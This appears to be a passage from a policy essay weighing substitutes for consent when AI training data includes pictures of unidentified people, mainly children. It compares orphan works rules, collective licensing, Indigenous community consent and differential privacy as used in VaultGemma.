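Institutions have hardly used the EU's orphan works scheme. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022), the database held 7,597 works in October 2022, eight years after the directive was due to take effect across the EU. It had held 18,649 in 2020, but most came from British institutions, which left the scheme with Brexit. Institutions mainly blamed the required searches for copyright owners. Finland lists 25 sources to consult and Germany lists 229. Even at ten minutes per search, looking for the owner of every picture in LAION-5B would occupy almost half a million people for a year.

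Of 40 organisations that answered a question about how often owners end a work's orphan status, 85 percent said never or rarely. Some took this as proof that the searches are thorough, while others thought that owners don't know anyone is using their work. A child in a training set would be even less likely to know.

The directive covers photographs in books and magazines but not standalone ones. In 2022, Commission staff advised against adding them, partly because they expected resistance from the image industry, which fears that pictures could be mistaken for orphan works once they lose their embedded data. Scraped pictures are especially likely to lose the details that lead back to an owner, since a dataset such as CommonPool does not record the page where a picture appeared.

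None of this clears the rights of the people in the pictures, because the directive leaves data protection and privacy law unchanged. A library could search properly for the copyright owner of an old school magazine, put the magazine online, and still violate the privacy of the pupils in it.

Lawmakers could write a similar scheme for personal data, and one of the directive's rules would carry over well. If a work has several owners, the institution needs permission from all those it has found and can go without it only for those it couldn't find. Under the same rule, a curator with a class photograph would have to ask every parent it could reach, and leave the picture out if any of them refused.

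The rest of the orphan works scheme fits unidentified people poorly. A librarian can look for a photographer in catalogues and registers, but a curator looking for an unnamed child would have to show her face to strangers or run it through face recognition software. A public database helps owners find their works, while a public database of children who have not been located would put them at risk. A library can pay a photographer the fee she missed, but no payment removes a child's picture from models already trained on it. Institutions may also use orphan works only for their public-interest missions and earn no more than the cost of digitising and publishing them, so a commercial image generator would not qualify.

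Extended collective licensing avoids the need to search for each copyright owner. A collecting society normally licenses works for the owners who have joined it and passes on the fees. Under Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a country may let the society's licence also cover owners who never joined. The society must represent enough owners of that type of work, treat non-members like members, publicise the scheme, and let any owner withdraw easily.

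This would be far more practical for developers, since one contract could cover millions of works. But no society represents people in photographs, and it is hard to see whom one could claim to represent. Photographers broadly agree that they want to be paid, whereas parents disagree about whether their children's pictures should be online at all. Owners who do nothing also stay in the scheme, which is tolerable when the worst result for them is an unclaimed fee. But the parents at the birthday party would be included by default unless they used another opt-out they had never heard of.

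### When a community decides

If a caption names a community but not the individuals pictured, a curator may still be able to find that community and ask it instead. Among the Australian pictures in LAION-5B, Human Rights Watch found First Nations children whom captions identified as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. One photograph shows toddlers dancing to a song in their Indigenous language, and another shows three boys in traditional body paint.

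The community may also have an interest that no single family can waive. Many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning, and Human Rights Watch argues that models that cannot unlearn their training data put these peoples at particular risk. The LAION reply that Human Rights Watch quoted covered only individuals and their guardians, not communities.

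Indigenous scholars and their allies have drafted principles for such cases. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba et al., 2020) sets out four: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them, and they should control how others use it. Those who hold the data should build respectful relationships with the people it comes from, and those people should judge what counts as a harm or a benefit.

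The CARE principles draw on the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The declaration calls on states to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent, through its representative institutions, before adopting laws or measures that may affect it. Consent sought after a scrape would not be prior. The declaration also calls for redress where others have taken a people's cultural property without such consent. Neither the declaration nor the CARE principles bind a company that copies web pages, but some institutions have voluntarily adopted similar ideas. The Smithsonian Institution, for example, has a category for digital material whose exposure could threaten a community's privacy and well-being.

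The reason to ask a community for consent is that research can harm people who contributed nothing to it. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Arizona State University researchers also used the samples for other studies, including one on ancient migrations, a subject that bears on the whole tribe's beliefs about its origins. The HHS committee cites this case as an example of harm to a group. It adds that tribes are recognised as sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule to their own communities, while many other groups do not have that status. Nobody has the authority to consent for all of a preschool's families or everyone who posts in a patients' forum.

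A group that consents on behalf of its members can also override them. Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include health, census and social information about individuals, even non-Indigenous people who live in the community. A council could approve the use of a picture that the child's mother would have refused, or block one she was happy to share. She might have opposed the council's leaders for years, or have moved away to escape them.

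The best reply is that the community's consent should be required in addition to the individual's. American research rules already work roughly this way, because the Common Rule leaves room for tribal laws that add protections. A tribe can therefore stop a study, but its approval does not replace each member's consent. The mother keeps her right to refuse. She may be unable to share a picture that the community wants to keep private, but few people lose much by staying out of a training set.

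This reply holds only if someone can ask the mother. When nobody knows who the toddlers are, the community's agreement is the only one available, so it becomes a substitute for the parents' consent. A community's refusal is therefore safer to rely on than its approval. If Warlpiri representatives refused, a curator could delete every picture whose caption mentions the Warlpiri, without having to identify anyone. If they approved, the curator would still not know what the toddlers' parents thought. An outsider could check either answer by asking the representatives, if the community agrees on who they are.

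### Limiting what a model can reveal

Differential privacy requires neither permission nor a list of people to protect, because it limits what a model can reveal about any training record. Let M be the training procedure, D the dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record blanked out. For every set S of possible models, the method guarantees that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. This closely resembles the definition of unlearning, except that the guarantee covers every record from the start. If somebody later asked for the removal of a single record, the developer could do nothing and still roughly meet that definition, with the same ε and δ.

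*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained this way from the beginning, using the same data as an earlier model, Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens of text. The software divided the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and processed about 518,000 of them at each of 100,000 steps. It calculated the gradient for each sequence separately, shortened any gradient above a fixed length, and added random noise. Large batches reduce the effect of the noise because the software averages over more sequences.

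The published guarantee is that ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence. Since e^2 is about 7.4, including a particular sequence in the data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. If a model trained without the Perth caption would complete it with both boys' names one time in a million, a model trained with the caption in one sequence would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million.

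The same calculation limits membership inference. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, no test can detect more than about 7.4 percent of the sequences that Google used. The best test of the ordinary OLMo model did only slightly better on average, but no such limit applies to tests of that model.

Sinha and colleagues also took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some. The protection considerably reduced the model's quality. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11, compared with 40 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6 for the much older GPT-2. The researchers estimate that training with differential privacy now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.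 The model probably has the most trouble learning rare facts, because the noise hides whatever appears in only a few sequences, whether an obscure date or a child's address.

The guarantee applies to a single sequence rather than to a person. A long blog post can fill several sequences, and Google's software sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate record. If a person appears in k sequences, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by k and raises δ. The table applies this rule to an outcome that would have a one-in-a-million chance without any of that person's records.

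| Sequences about the person | e^(2k) | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | About 400 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | About 2.2 percent |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |

A calculation tailored to VaultGemma might give tighter limits, but the protection would still weaken with every extra record of the same person. A developer can avoid this by limiting the combined effect of all of one person's records, but only if it knows which records belong to the same person. A company that trains on its own users' messages can group them by account, but a scraper has no accounts to use. The girl at the swimming carnival may appear on her school's website, an aunt's blog and a local newspaper's page, without a name on any of them. To group those pictures, the developer would have to run face recognition on everyone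 in its data. Unidentified people therefore get a guarantee only for each picture or sequence, which gives the least protection to the children who appear most often.

A developer could instead group records by website. Treating everything on the preschool's site as one unit would protect all the children there without identifying any of them. But copies on other sites would be outside the unit, and the model could learn very little from any large site.

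Google released VaultGemma's weights, so anyone can try to extract training data from the model, and a clear success would count against the guarantee. But no test of the weights can confirm the value of ε, which depends on how Google carried out the training. Unless Google supplies a proof, outsiders have to trust its published account. Differential privacy also doesn't help a parent who objects to the use itself, since the developer still collects the data and trains on it.

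### How the substitutes compare

| Substitute | Whose permission it replaces | Who decides | What it protects | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver by a review board | The research subject's or a parent's | A committee without a stake in the project | The subjects' welfare, as the board judges it | Federal inspectors can read the board's reasons |
| Orphan works scheme | A missing copyright owner's | The library or other institution, after a search | The owner's right to return and receive payment | Anyone can look up the work in a database |
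| Extended collective licence | That of owners who have not joined the society | A collecting society | Fees and the right to withdraw | Whether the society is representative and publicised the scheme |
| Consent by a community | That of members nobody can reach | The community's representatives | Shared customs, and the group's control over its data | The representatives can confirm their answer |
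| Differential privacy | Nobody's | The developer, who chooses ε | Each record, against disclosure by the model | Tests can disprove the guarantee but not confirm it |

A waiver, a licence or a community's approval may justify using data. Differential privacy and leaving out whole sources only limit harm, though both would probably help a developer that relies on legitimate interest. A better system could combine these measures, with an independent board approving a dataset on condition that the developer excluded school websites, honoured communities' refusals, published a notice and trained with differential privacy. This would protect the girl far better than leaving the decision to the developer, but she would still not have consented.

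Some existing schemes allow for this by letting the person's own decision override the substitute. An owner can end a work's orphan status, and a board cannot waive consent for someone who has refused. Any substitute for the girl's permission should likewise lapse when she is old enough to answer, but this will help her only if someone can find her picture by then.
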